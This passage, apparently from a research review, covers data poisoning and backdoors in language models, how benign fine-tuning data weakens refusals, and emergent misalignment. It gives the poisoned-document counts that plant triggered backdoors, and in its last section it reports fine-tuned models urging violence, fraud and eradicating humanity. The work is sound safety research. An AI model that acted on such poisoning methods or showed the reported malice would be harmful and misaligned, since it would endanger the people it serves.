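At every dataset size, exactly half of the harmful requests were paired with a compliant answer and the other half with a refusal. Adding benign data therefore lowered the share of harmful examples in the whole dataset, but not the share of compliant answers among the harmful requests, where the model has to choose between complying and refusing. A customer's file with a few accidental harmful examples probably contains hardly any refusals. With so few refusals to counteract them, a smaller number of harmful examples might do the same damage, but Souly and colleagues did not test this.

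Some evidence suggests that the pattern extends beyond this backdoor. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), 100 poisoned examples had a nearly constant effect on a different unwanted behaviour as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples.

### The same pattern in pretraining

Souly and colleagues ran their main experiments on pretraining, the first stage of training. They trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. Larger models are normally trained on more text, about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, so the planted documents made up a much smaller share of the larger models' data.

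With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. With 100 documents, the backdoor did not work.

Later training on clean text weakened a backdoor in this setting too. The team trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch to German after a trigger. When training continued on clean data only, the success rate declined slowly over at least 1,700 further steps. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), models trained with a very low share of poisoned data showed almost no triggered behaviour after post-training, the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. The number of documents needed to create a backdoor in pretraining may therefore be too small for the backdoor to survive post-training.

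### A coordinate calculated from the weights

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, looked for signs of harmful fine-tuning in models' weights, without running the models or seeing their training data. Their measure, s_H, compares the change in a model's weights with the changes that purely harmful and purely non-harmful data produce.

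To calculate it, they first fine-tuned reference models on pure datasets, which contained only harmful examples, only refusals or only benign tasks. They subtracted the original weights from each model's fine-tuned weights and averaged the differences within each group. The average for harmful data is μ_C. The average for non-harmful data, μ_N, gives equal weight to the refusal group and the benign group. For any other fine-tuned model, they then look for the two numbers γ_C and γ_N, neither of them negative, that bring

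γ_C × μ_C + γ_N × μ_N

as close as possible to that model's own change in weights. The coordinate is

s_H = γ_C ÷ (γ_C + γ_N),

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the change in weights matches only the harmful reference, s_H is 1. If it matches only the non-harmful reference, s_H is 0. With γ_C at 0.3 and γ_N at 0.9, s_H is 0.25.

The team then combined three dataset sizes (50, 100 and 200 examples) with six harmful shares (0, 10, 20, 40, 50 and 100%). For each combination, they trained five copies of each of four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Every copy was trained for exactly 100 steps, whatever the size of its dataset, and the standard batch size was 16.

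The coordinate s_H varied with the share of harmful examples rather than their number. Changing the dataset size by up to a factor of four at the same share moved s_H by only 0.009 to 0.016 on average. When two datasets had the same number of harmful examples, the one with the higher share always produced the higher s_H. The next table gives the percentage of the variation in s_H that each regression explained on runs left out of the fit.

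| Model | Share alone | Share and number together |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.3% | 96.2% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 96.9% | 97.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 92.2% | 98.0% |

The number of harmful examples alone explained 61 to 76% of the variation, but most of this comes from the design of the grid, where datasets with more harmful examples also tend to have higher shares (a correlation of 0.78). Even if s_H rose linearly with the share and did not depend on the number, the number would still appear to explain 61% of the variation. Adding the number to the share improved the prediction by 5.8 percentage points for OLMo but only 0.1 for Mistral, so any separate effect of the number is small.

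These results describe only the models' weights, and Bao and colleagues report no harmfulness scores for the models in this grid. They compared s_H with behaviour in a separate set of 300 models, which they tested with four kinds of jailbreak. Jailbreaks generally succeeded more often on models with a higher s_H, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.93. But each of those models was trained on only one kind of data, so the correlation largely reflects the difference between training on purely harmful and purely non-harmful data. After the team controlled for the kind of data and the length of training, the correlation fell to 0.52 for Llama, about 0.3 for Qwen and OLMo, and −0.18 for Mistral.

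A further experiment used mixtures closer to a real customer's file. The team fine-tuned Llama and Qwen for one epoch on 10,000 varied examples, with harmful shares from zero to 10%, and jailbreaks succeeded more often as the share rose. At a share of 1%, or 100 harmful examples, the success rate for Llama was 38 percentage points higher than for a model trained on the same requests answered with refusals. For Qwen the gap was 12 points. These runs show that a 1% share can substantially increase jailbreak success. They can't separate the effect of the share from that of the number, because the dataset size was fixed and the two rose together.

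### Why both results can hold

Neither team reconciles its result with the other's. The explanation below is inferred from how they trained their models, and neither team tested it.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) measures how much one training example contributes to a model's behaviour. The method adds up the changes in the loss on a chosen test case each time training uses the example. For a small step, the loss falls by roughly the learning rate times g, the dot product of the gradients for the training example and the test case. g is large when both gradients would move the weights in the same direction. *Reciprocity in Machine Learning* (2022) gives the full sum, which omits effects that grow with the square of the learning rate.

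Suppose the test case is a compliant answer to a harmful request that was not in the training data. Each step averages the gradients of one batch, and on average a fraction p of the batch is harmful. Over T steps at learning rate η, the harmful examples push the model towards compliance by about

push ≈ η × T × p × g.

If training runs for E epochs with a batch size of B, the number of steps is T = N × E ÷ B. The share is p = k ÷ N, so the dataset size cancels out:

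push ≈ η × E × k × g ÷ B.

If the number of epochs is fixed, how far the harmful examples push the model depends on their number. Adding benign examples makes the harmful ones rarer in each batch but also adds training steps, so the model still sees each harmful example once per epoch. If the number of steps is fixed instead, the push depends on the harmful examples' share, because the model sees each one less often in a larger dataset.

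Souly and colleagues fixed the number of epochs at one, and Bao and colleagues fixed the number of steps at 100. The table shows what happens to 20 harmful examples under each design. Training presents harmful examples T × B × p times, where T is the number of steps, B is the batch size, and p is the share of examples that are harmful.

| Design | N | Harmful share | Steps | Harmful presentations |
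|---|---|---|---|---|
| One epoch, batch size 32 | 1,000 | 2% | about 31 | 20 |
| One epoch, batch size 32 | 10,000 | 0.2% | about 313 | 20 |
| One epoch, batch size 32 | 100,000 | 0.02% | 3,125 | 20 |
| 100 steps, batch size 16 | 50 | 40% | 100 | 640 |
| 100 steps, batch size 16 | 100 | 20% | 100 | 320 |
| 100 steps, batch size 16 | 200 | 10% | 100 | 160 |

In the 100-step design, the model sees 1,600 examples, counting repeats. It sees each of the 20 harmful examples 32 times in the smallest dataset but eight times in the largest. Harmful training falls to a quarter while the number of distinct harmful examples stays the same, so we should expect the outcome to change.

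The definition of s_H also biases the result towards the share, however long the training. Because s_H is a ratio, it stays the same if γ_C and γ_N both double. If the team added benign data to 20 harmful examples and kept the number of epochs fixed, then in the simplest case the harmful part of the change in weights would stay the same while the benign part grew. s_H would fall, even though the model might comply with just as many harmful requests as before. Running the grid with a fixed number of epochs would therefore not show whether damage depends on the number or the share, unless the team also tested the models' answers.

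### What the approximation leaves out

The formula treats the tenth showing of a harmful example as equal to the first showing of a new one. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) compared repeated and distinct examples of a harmless trait, training Qwen3-8B to answer in German when a certain name appeared in the prompt. In one set-up, they trained it on 5,000 examples carrying the trait, shown ten times each and mixed with clean examples. In another, they used 50,000 different ones once each, with the same share and almost exactly the same number of steps. The success rate averaged 72% and 77% in two sets of runs with repetition, and 84% without it. Ten times as many distinct examples made only a modest difference, roughly as the formula predicts.

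Repetition may work differently for other behaviours. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), models trained for the same number of updates reasoned better after more passes through fewer examples. By contrast, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that fresh examples lowered the loss but repeated passes did not. The evidence on safety is also mixed. According to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), one earlier study found slightly less harm after five epochs than after one, while another found that harm generally grew with the number of epochs. One reason to expect diminishing returns from repetition is that an example changes the weights less once the model has fitted it, so g shrinks during training.

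Lowering the learning rate raises the number of harmful examples needed, but by less than the formula predicts. According to the formula, a model trained at a sixteenth of the learning rate needs 16 times as many harmful examples for the same push. In the German-switching experiment on GPT-3.5 Turbo, it needed 4.5 times as many. Many training runs lower the learning rate over time, and the formula can account for this by using the rate in effect when the model sees each example. This fits a result from Souly and colleagues, who found that when the learning rate declined steadily, harmful examples at the end of the run had little effect, while evenly spread ones worked about as well as before.

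The formula does worst on batch size. With the number of epochs fixed, it predicts a stronger effect from smaller batches because there are more steps. Clarke and colleagues found the opposite when they mixed 500 examples carrying the trait with 100,000 clean ones and trained for ten epochs. The model never answered in German with batches of 16, 32 or 64, but it did in all three runs with batches of 256, at peak rates of 2 to 24%.

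They also found that the number of examples does not reliably predict success when it is close to the minimum needed. With 500 examples and a batch size of 128, increasing the clean data from 25,000 to 200,000 examples cut the peak success rate from 10–24% to 2% or less. With 1,500, the rate stayed between 42 and 62% even with 400,000 clean examples. They suggest that learning suffers when a batch contains fewer than one such example on average. That can't be a general rule, since the backdoor in Llama still formed when fewer than one batch in a hundred contained a harmful example. However, the Llama examples openly displayed the behaviour, while the German trait came from lists of numbers containing no German, which is a much fainter signal.

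The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights, may explain part of the mismatch. The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but most fine-tuning uses Adam or a variant, which rescales each weight's update according to the size of its recent gradients. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) showed that plain gradient descent learns rare words slowly and that their rarity slows Adam less. If rare harmful examples behave like rare words, Adam gives them more influence than their share implies. In the experiments with the German trait, a Gemma model learned the trait with a variant of Adam but did not learn it at all with plain gradient descent.

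The formula also uses a single value of g for every harmful example. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), one 5% subset of the bad training data made a model misbehave in 20% of its answers, and another subset of the same size made it misbehave in up to 60%. The formula also has no term for benign examples, although their gradients can oppose the harmful push or add to it.

### An experiment that would decide between them

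Four fine-tuning runs on the same model would show whether damage depends on the number of distinct harmful examples, their share of the dataset, or the number of times harmful examples appear during training, counting repeats. All four runs would use the same constant learning rate and a batch size of 20. The datasets would contain no triggers or refusals, and the test would measure how often the model complies with ordinary harmful requests.

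| Run | N | Harmful examples | Share | Epochs | Steps | Harmful presentations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 10 | 500 | 200 |
| B | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% | 10 | 5,000 | 200 |
| C | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% | 1 | 500 | 20 |
| D | 10,000 | 200 | 2% | 1 | 500 | 200 |

If the number of distinct harmful examples determines the damage, run D should be the most harmful and the other three about equal. If the share determines it, A and D should be equally harmful, and more harmful than B and C. If the number of presentations determines it, A, B and D should be equally harmful and C the least harmful.

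Each combination of dataset size and epochs would also need a run on purely benign data, since ten passes through 10,000 benign examples could weaken refusals more than one pass does. Repeating the runs with different random seeds and different selections of harmful examples would show how much of any gap is due to chance. A second round with other batch sizes would test the weakest part of the formula.

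Until someone runs such an experiment, a provider that trains every file for the same number of epochs has little reason to assume that adding benign data makes harmful examples safe.

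## Why benign examples do not cancel harmful ones

Adding benign examples to a dataset reduces the share of harmful ones but does little to counteract their effect. To counteract it, the benign examples would have to train the model to refuse harmful requests, and most contain neither a harmful request nor a refusal. Some make the model more likely to comply, so fine-tuning on purely benign data can also weaken refusals.

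### What happens in a batch

An example's gradient shows, for each weight in the model, how the loss on that example would change if the weight changed slightly. Each training step averages the gradients of the examples in a batch and uses the average to adjust the weights slightly.

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, apply the approximation by Pruthi and colleagues to language models. A step on one example lowers the loss on a test case by about the learning rate η times g, the dot product of the two gradients. In a batch of B examples, the values of g average too:

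fall in loss ≈ η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) ÷ B.

The test case is again a compliant answer to an unseen harmful request. Harmful examples have a positive g, so they make compliance more likely. A safety example that shows a refusal should have a negative g and undo part of this effect. A film review labelled "positive" probably has a g close to zero and makes little difference. A benign example with a positive g adds to the effect of the harmful examples, though usually less than another harmful example would.

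If a model is fine-tuned for one pass, in batches of 32, on 10,000 examples of which 1% are harmful, the chance that a batch contains no harmful examples is 0.99³², or 72.5%. About 27.5% of batches, or 86 of the 312 full batches, therefore contain at least one. About 73 of those contain exactly one, which has a weight of 1/32 in the average gradient for that step. The other 226 or so steps use only benign examples.

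Over the whole pass, the 100 harmful examples and the 9,900 benign ones together lower the loss by about

η × (100 × g_harmful + 9,900 × g_benign) ÷ 32,

where g_harmful and g_benign are the averages for each group. The two groups cancel if g_benign is −1/99 of g_harmful. Each benign example would need to oppose compliance only about 1% as strongly as a harmful example promotes it. If the benign average were equally small but positive, the benign data would double the push towards compliance.

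The effect of adding more benign data therefore depends on the sign of a very small average. More benign data helps if the average is negative, makes things worse if it is positive, and makes no difference if it is zero. The last case fits the result from Souly and colleagues, in which a hundredfold increase in benign data hardly weakened a backdoor.

### Do benign examples push back?

*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar the effects of benign and harmful training are. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples each. They then compared the changes in one group of weights after 25 steps using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two changes point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity was 0.11 and 0.29 between ordinary benign data and each of two harmful datasets, and 0.26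 between the two harmful datasets.

There is no sign in these numbers that benign data counteracts harmful data. They also don't prove that benign data reinforces harmful data, because any fine-tuning teaches a model some of the same things, such as the format of the examples. After a longer run on 100 ordinary examples, the model's average harmfulness score was 1.00 on a scale from 1 to 5, practically the same as before.

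Adding safety examples to a fine-tuning dataset can partly offset the harmful ones. Qi and colleagues tested this with the 100 harmful examples that had raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 91.8%. Adding ten safety examples lowered the rate to 72.1%, 50 lowered it to 26.4% and 100 lowered it to 23.0%. Even with one refusal for every harmful answer, the model remained far more harmful than before fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues suggest that imitating refusals may not restore the safety that the original training achieved with human ratings.

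### The zero point of a dose curve

Fine-tuning on benign data alone, the zero point of a dose curve, can raise measured harm well above the original model's level. Qi and colleagues showed this in 2023 with two public collections of everyday instructions and answers. Alpaca has about 52,000 examples written by an older OpenAI model, and Dolly has about 15,000 written by employees of the software company Databricks. They also used LLaVA-Instruct, which contains questions about images. The table gives the percentage of answers to harmful requests that received the worst grade, before and after one pass through each dataset.

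| Model | Benign data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

The Llama-2 runs used the officially recommended settings, with a batch size of 128. Smaller batches and a higher learning rate generally did more damage, but extra epochs did not always. The damage also varied by topic, and requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning became more likely to be answered than most others.

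These models are old, but newer ones show the same effect. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 random examples for three epochs. They tested it on DirectHarm4, a set of direct harmful requests. The percentage of answers that a safety classifier judged harmful rose from 11.0% to 61.8% after training on Alpaca and to 80.5% after training on Dolly. DirectHarm4 is a severe test because its compilers chose kinds of request that fine-tuned models often answer. Wang and colleagues found much less damage when they trained the same model on 1,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. Its average harmfulness score on another set of requests rose from 1.01 to 1.13 out of 5.

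The curve can start at different points even in similar experiments. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, and Zhang and colleagues both trained three models on random samples of 1,000 examples and averaged the results of three runs. They used the same DirectHarm4 requests and safety classifier. The original models gave harmful answers 9 to 13% of the time.

| Model | Alpaca, Li and colleagues | Dolly, Li and colleagues | Alpaca, Zhang and colleagues | Dolly, Zhang and colleagues |
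|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 25.0% | 55.3% | 36.8% | 37.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.5% | 54.0% | 26.3% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.5% | 50.5% | 26.3% | 26.8% |

Dolly did about twice as much damage as Alpaca in one study and about the same in the other. In the experiments by Qi and colleagues, Alpaca did more damage, but it is over three times as large as Dolly and so involved more training. Differences in training settings may explain why the results conflict. Because published results don't reliably predict how much damage a benign dataset will do, a company has to fine-tune its own model on the data and measure it.

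Some of the damage seen when no harmful examples are added may come from examples that are not quite benign. Llama Guard flagged 0.6% of the ordinary Alpaca examples that Wang and colleagues used. At that rate, the full dataset would contain about 300 flagged examples, more than researchers add on purpose in many experiments. A flag doesn't prove that an example is harmful. Some researchers first remove overtly harmful entries with a keyword search, but this can miss mild cases, such as a question in Dolly about how to fake an illness to stay home from school, paired with a helpful answer.

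### Why harmless data weakens refusals

Qi and colleagues suggested two explanations. The model may forget its safety training as it learns something new, or training it to be more helpful may make it less likely to refuse. Zhang and colleagues looked for evidence in the internal activations of Llama-3-8B. They compared activations for harmful and harmless prompts to find a direction associated with recognising harm. They then compared activations for harmful answers and refusals to the same prompts to find a direction associated with complying.

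After benign fine-tuning, the activations for harmful requests moved noticeably along the compliance direction but only slightly along the other direction. Harmful and harmless requests were still easy to tell apart. The model seems as able to recognise harmful requests as before, but more willing to answer them.

This supports the second explanation, but the compliance direction comes from comparing refusals with harmful answers, so it reflects the harmful content of those answers as well as willingness to comply. Movement along this direction also accompanies the damage but may not cause it. A better test is to train on examples chosen for their predicted effect and check whether the damage follows.

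### Tracing the damage to particular examples

If gradients explain the damage, examples in the same benign dataset should differ widely in how much harm they do. To test this, He, Xia and Henderson picked 100 benign examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful examples more than those of refusals (*What Is in Your Safe Data?*, 2024). According to a summary in *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), training on these examples raised the attack success rate above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random ones.

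Guan and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama-2-7B-Chat with their own selection method, which looks for outliers and needs no harmful examples for reference. The table gives average harmfulness scores on a scale of 1 to 5. The original model scored 1.18, and a model trained on 100 harmful examples scored 3.55.

| Training data | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
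| The full dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| 100 examples chosen by the 2024 method | 3.52 | 3.40 |
| 100 outliers | 3.47 | 3.71 |

The selected benign examples did about as much damage as openly harmful ones. Guan and colleagues then mixed outliers with ordinary examples from Dolly. In a dataset of 2,000 examples, 20 outliers (1%) made the model clearly more harmful after one epoch than randomly chosen examples did. They reported the size of the increase only in a plot. Smaller batches again did more damage.

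Later training on other benign data reduced the harm but did not remove it. A model trained on 100 outliers and then on 2,000 clinical questions and answers scored between 2.78 and 3.39 for harmfulness, depending on the learning rate in the second stage. A model trained only on the clinical data scored 1.31. The highest learning rate reduced harm the most, perhaps because it made the model forget more of the first stage.

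Some benign examples instead make a model less likely to comply with harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues ranked the examples in each dataset by how far they would shift the model towards compliance, then trained models separately on the 1,000 highest-ranked and the 1,000 lowest-ranked. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 84.8% of the DirectHarm4 requests after training on the highest-ranked Dolly examples and 3.3% after training on the lowest-ranked, compared with 11.0% for the original model. With the lowest-ranked Alpaca examples, the figure was 0.8%. Refusals in the datasets may explain part of this reduction. Guan and colleagues removed refusals before their own experiments.

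These experiments prove that a few benign examples can be enough to cause damage, but not that a few examples cause most of the damage in an ordinary dataset. Testing that requires removing the suspected examples and training on the rest. When Zhang and colleagues removed the highest-ranked 20% from their samples of 10,000, the percentage of harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B fell from 61.8% to 32.5% for Alpaca and from 80.5% to 47.0% for Dolly. Both figures are still about three to four times the original model's, so the remaining 8,000 examples did considerable damage as well.

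Reddy and colleagues ran a similar test on Tulu 3, a collection of 939,343 training examples. They removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers, trained four models on the rest, and measured how often an automated jailbreak succeeded.

| Model | All data | Random 20% removed | Most similar 20% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 30.3% |
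| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 7.0% |

Removing the selected examples helped more than removing random ones in every model, so the gradients carried information about which examples mattered. But for Llama 3.2 1B, removing 40% instead of 20% raised the jailbreak's success rate to 39.0%, slightly higher than with no removal. At that point, the filter was probably removing examples that helped the model refuse.

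### What the damaging examples have in common

Several teams found that long, open-ended answers did more damage than short factual ones. Among the 1,000 Alpaca examples that Li and colleagues ranked as most damaging, answers averaged 333 to 354 tokens, depending on the model, compared with 138 across the whole dataset. Between 516 and 872 of the 1,000 were point-by-point answers, compared with 276 in a typical sample of that size. He, Xia and Henderson also found many lists, along with maths questions. Zhang and colleagues found that brainstorming and general questions in Dolly ranked high for damage, while classification and questions about a supplied text ranked low.

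Li and colleagues suggest that long, structured answers disrupt the model's habit of giving short refusals to harmful requests. That is plausible, but Guan and colleagues found that training on random examples with very short answers also made Llama-2 much more harmful, though less useful because it tended to reply in a word or two. Their explanation is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, which are the same words that training on very short answers changes.

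This could explain why Llama models in *Surgery* and *Antibody* became more harmful after training on film reviews, where the answer is a one-word label, than after training on maths. It doesn't explain why Qwen-3.5-4B did the reverse, or why classification examples ranked low in Dolly.

Reddy and colleagues found no consistent link between an example's length and whether their filter removed it. The removed examples were clearly shorter than the rest in six of 11 parts of Tulu 3, and longer in two. In the maths and coding parts, the filter more often removed word problems solved with simple step-by-step arithmetic, short programming tasks and transcripts in which code had failed to run. They suggest that direct answers may reinforce a general habit of immediate compliance. They stress that they only compared removed and retained examples, and did not test whether any of these features causes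 damage.

The methods often disagree about which examples are most damaging. Li and colleagues compared several by training models on each method's top 1,000. For Llama-3-8B and Alpaca, the model trained on the 2024 gradient method's selection answered 49.0% of DirectHarm4 requests harmfully, against 25.0% for random examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same method did worse than random selection, at 11.0% against 22.5%. Li and colleagues' own method reached about 50% in both cases. Each team reports that its own method works best overall, which is a reason to wait for an independent comparison.

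### Harmless requests that the model would refuse

Safety-trained models sometimes refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how computer viruses differ from worms. Fine-tuning on helpful answers to such requests teaches the model to answer requests it would have refused. Wang and colleagues built a dataset of such examples to test whether the model then also answers harmful requests, an effect they called safety offset learning.

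Llama Guard flagged none of the examples, but fine-tuning on them still made the model more harmful than ordinary benign data did. After 300 steps on 1,000 of them, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average harmfulness score was 2.82, compared with 1.13 for ordinary benign data and 4.64 for openly harmful data. A company that teaches computer security or toxicology could have many such examples for legitimate reasons. However, Wang and colleagues made theirs deliberately, and naturally occurring ones may have a weaker effect.

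They then varied the share of these examples in a dataset of 1,000, filling the rest with ordinary Alpaca examples. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 1,000 steps on each version.

| Share of refusal-prone examples | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without a refusal phrase | 11% | 15% | 15% | 30% | 72% | 94% |
| Average harmfulness score (1 to 5) | 1.33 | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.48 | 2.27 | 2.47 |

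With ordinary data alone, the figures were 4% and 1.04. Most of the damage appears above a share of 70%, whereas the curves for harmful examples usually rise fastest at low shares. A small share of these examples is therefore much less dangerous than the same share of harmful ones. The two measures also differ at a share of 100%, where almost no answers contained a refusal phrase but the average score was still below 3, the midpoint of the scale, so many answers gave little harmful help.

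The second test kept all 1,000 refusal-prone examples and added ordinary data, either dialogue summaries (SAMSum) or maths problems (GSM8K).

| Ordinary examples added | 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries: no refusal phrase | 94% | 79% | 86% | 95% | 96% |
| Summaries: harmfulness score | 2.47 | 1.76 | 1.86 | 2.43 | 1.90 |
| Maths: no refusal phrase | 94% | 86% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
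| Maths: harmfulness score | 2.47 | 2.04 | 1.78 | 2.00 | 1.53 |

The added data lowered the harmfulness score in every mixture, but the score did not fall steadily as the amount grew. The ups and downs may be noise, since the table has only one result for each mixture. Only the largest amount of maths reduced the first measure substantially, to 56%, which is still far above the 3% for a model trained on maths alone.

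Comparing the two tests suggests that the share does not decide the outcome. With 300 refusal-prone examples in 1,000 (30%), only 15% of answers lacked a refusal phrase. With 1,000 in 3,000 (33%), 96% of answers lacked one when the ordinary data was summaries, and 56% when it was maths. The larger number of refusal-prone examples may explain the gap, but the ordinary data also differed, and the paper does not state how long training lasted in the second test. If it lasted 1,000 steps, as in the first test, the model saw refusal-prone examples about 1,300 times, close to the first test's 1,200. The difference would then have to come from the greater variety of examples or the kind of ordinary data, rather than from repetition.

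### How well gradients explain the damage

There is some evidence for several predictions of the gradient explanation: refusals counteract harmful examples, unrelated data does not remove much of the damage, and examples that affect the model in the same way as harmful ones do similar harm even when their content is harmless.

Wang and colleagues tested the role of direction more closely by keeping 100 benign answers fixed and changing only the wording of the requests. The original model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of the requests in the four versions, and the harmfulness scores after training were 1.07, 1.62, 1.72 and 2.03, respectively. The answers were identical, so their content cannot explain the increase. The researchers did only one run at each refusal level.

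A matching test with refusals was inconclusive. If learning to answer causes the damage, training the model to refuse the same requests should cause none. The attack success rate fell to zero, but one version of the model also refused every harmless request in a separate test, and another refused 66.5% of them. Models that refuse this often would have a low attack success rate whether or not the explanation was right.

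Other results suggest that gradient similarity measures more than a push towards compliance. Reddy and colleagues' filter removed 39% and 41% of the examples in two safety-related parts of Tulu 3, about twice the overall rate, and some of the removed examples were refusals. Under the simple explanation, refusals should have a negative g and be kept. The filter probably also detected shared topics, since a refusal to discuss a crime and an answer that helps with it share much of their vocabulary. The outlier method finds damaging examples without comparing them with harmful ones, so the size of an example's effect on the model may matter as well as its direction.

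Gradients also change during training, but most selection methods calculate them only once. Training on code with security flaws can make a model give harmful answers in conversations unrelated to programming. Reddy and colleagues tested whether the gradients of those answers were closer to the gradients of flawed code or of similar secure code. In the original Mistral model, a flawed example was closer than a secure one 43% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In the model already fine-tuned on flawed code, it was closer 87% of the time. Calculating gradients only before training would not have revealed the connection.

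None of these studies measured g for the benign examples in a mixture and then used it to predict the harm at each share. The batch formula does make such a prediction. For a dataset of fixed size, the total push towards compliance is proportional to

g_benign + p × (g_harmful − g_benign),

where p is the harmful share. The benign data sets the starting point of the dose curve and also changes its slope slightly. At low shares, two benign datasets should therefore give curves of nearly the same steepness at different heights, at least until the harmfulness score approaches its maximum.

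The existing sweeps can't confirm this prediction. In *Antibody*, film reviews led to more harm than maths at a harmful share of 20%, but a comparison at one share cannot show whether film reviews raised the starting point or made the curve steeper. Testing it would require a full sweep for each benign dataset, including a run with no harmful examples. The sweeps would also need to cover several models, because a benign dataset that raises the curve for one model may lower it for another.

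## Mixtures that cause broad misalignment, and how dilution can hide it

The harmful examples described so far answer requests that the model should refuse. A dataset can also contain bad answers to ordinary requests, such as wrong medical advice or code with security holes. Training on enough of these can make a model malicious in conversations about unrelated topics. On ordinary test questions, this behaviour usually appears only when the bad answers make up at least a quarter of the data, far more than it takes to weaken refusals. But models trained on smaller shares can still misbehave when a prompt resembles the bad training data.

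### Malice that nobody asked for

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then recommended violence as a way to make quick cash and argued for eradicating humanity. Domingues and colleagues count a change as emergent misalignment only if the prompt and the bad content are both outside the subject of the training data and the model has not simply become less capable. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice does not qualify just because it gives more bad medical advice.

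A model that has lost its refusals does harmful things when users ask for them, whereas an emergently misaligned model brings up harmful ideas in response to innocent requests. The two kinds of damage can occur separately. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used incorrect advice to fine-tune both the ordinary GPT-4o and a version that had never learned to refuse, and the two became about equally misaligned.

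### Mixing correct and incorrect answers

The OpenAI team generated 6,000 requests in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. GPT-4o wrote a correct, an obviously incorrect and a subtly incorrect answer to each request. The team also made secure and insecure answers to 6,000 coding requests. Every dataset containing only incorrect answers caused misalignment, and subtle errors caused slightly more than obvious ones.

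To measure broad misalignment, the researchers asked each fine-tuned model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5 for malice, and a 4 or 5 counted as misaligned. One model trained on incorrect car advice suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

The team then mixed correct and incorrect answers, keeping each dataset at 6,000 examples. With subtly incorrect health advice, misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the dataset (1,500 examples) was incorrect. With insecure code, they appeared at 75% (4,500 examples), and the misalignment was mild. The team warned that 25% is not a safe limit, because researchers had previously changed models' behaviour by poisoning much smaller shares of the data.

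*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) found a similar range, also by fine-tuning GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples. The table gives the percentage of answers to unrelated questions that a judge model graded as malicious.

| Incorrect share | Finance, obvious errors | Finance, subtle errors | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
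| 75% | 9.5 | 5.0 | 0 |
| 90% | 22.5 | 38.9 | 0 |

The paper's discussion warns of a tenfold rise in dangerous answers when 10 to 25% of the data is incorrect, but these results show no such rise.

As the share of harmful data grows, models misbehave on the subject of that data before they misbehave more broadly. In the same study, the model trained on 50% obviously wrong financial advice gave dangerous answers to about 10% of finance questions, while its answers to unrelated questions were still clean. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI saw the same order with code. As the insecure share grew, the models began writing insecure code before they misbehaved in other ways. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026) found a similar pattern when diluting weights instead of data. As the researchers blended a misaligned model's weight changes with a benign model's, the broad misalignment faded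 before the narrow behaviour.

### A feature that rises before the behaviour

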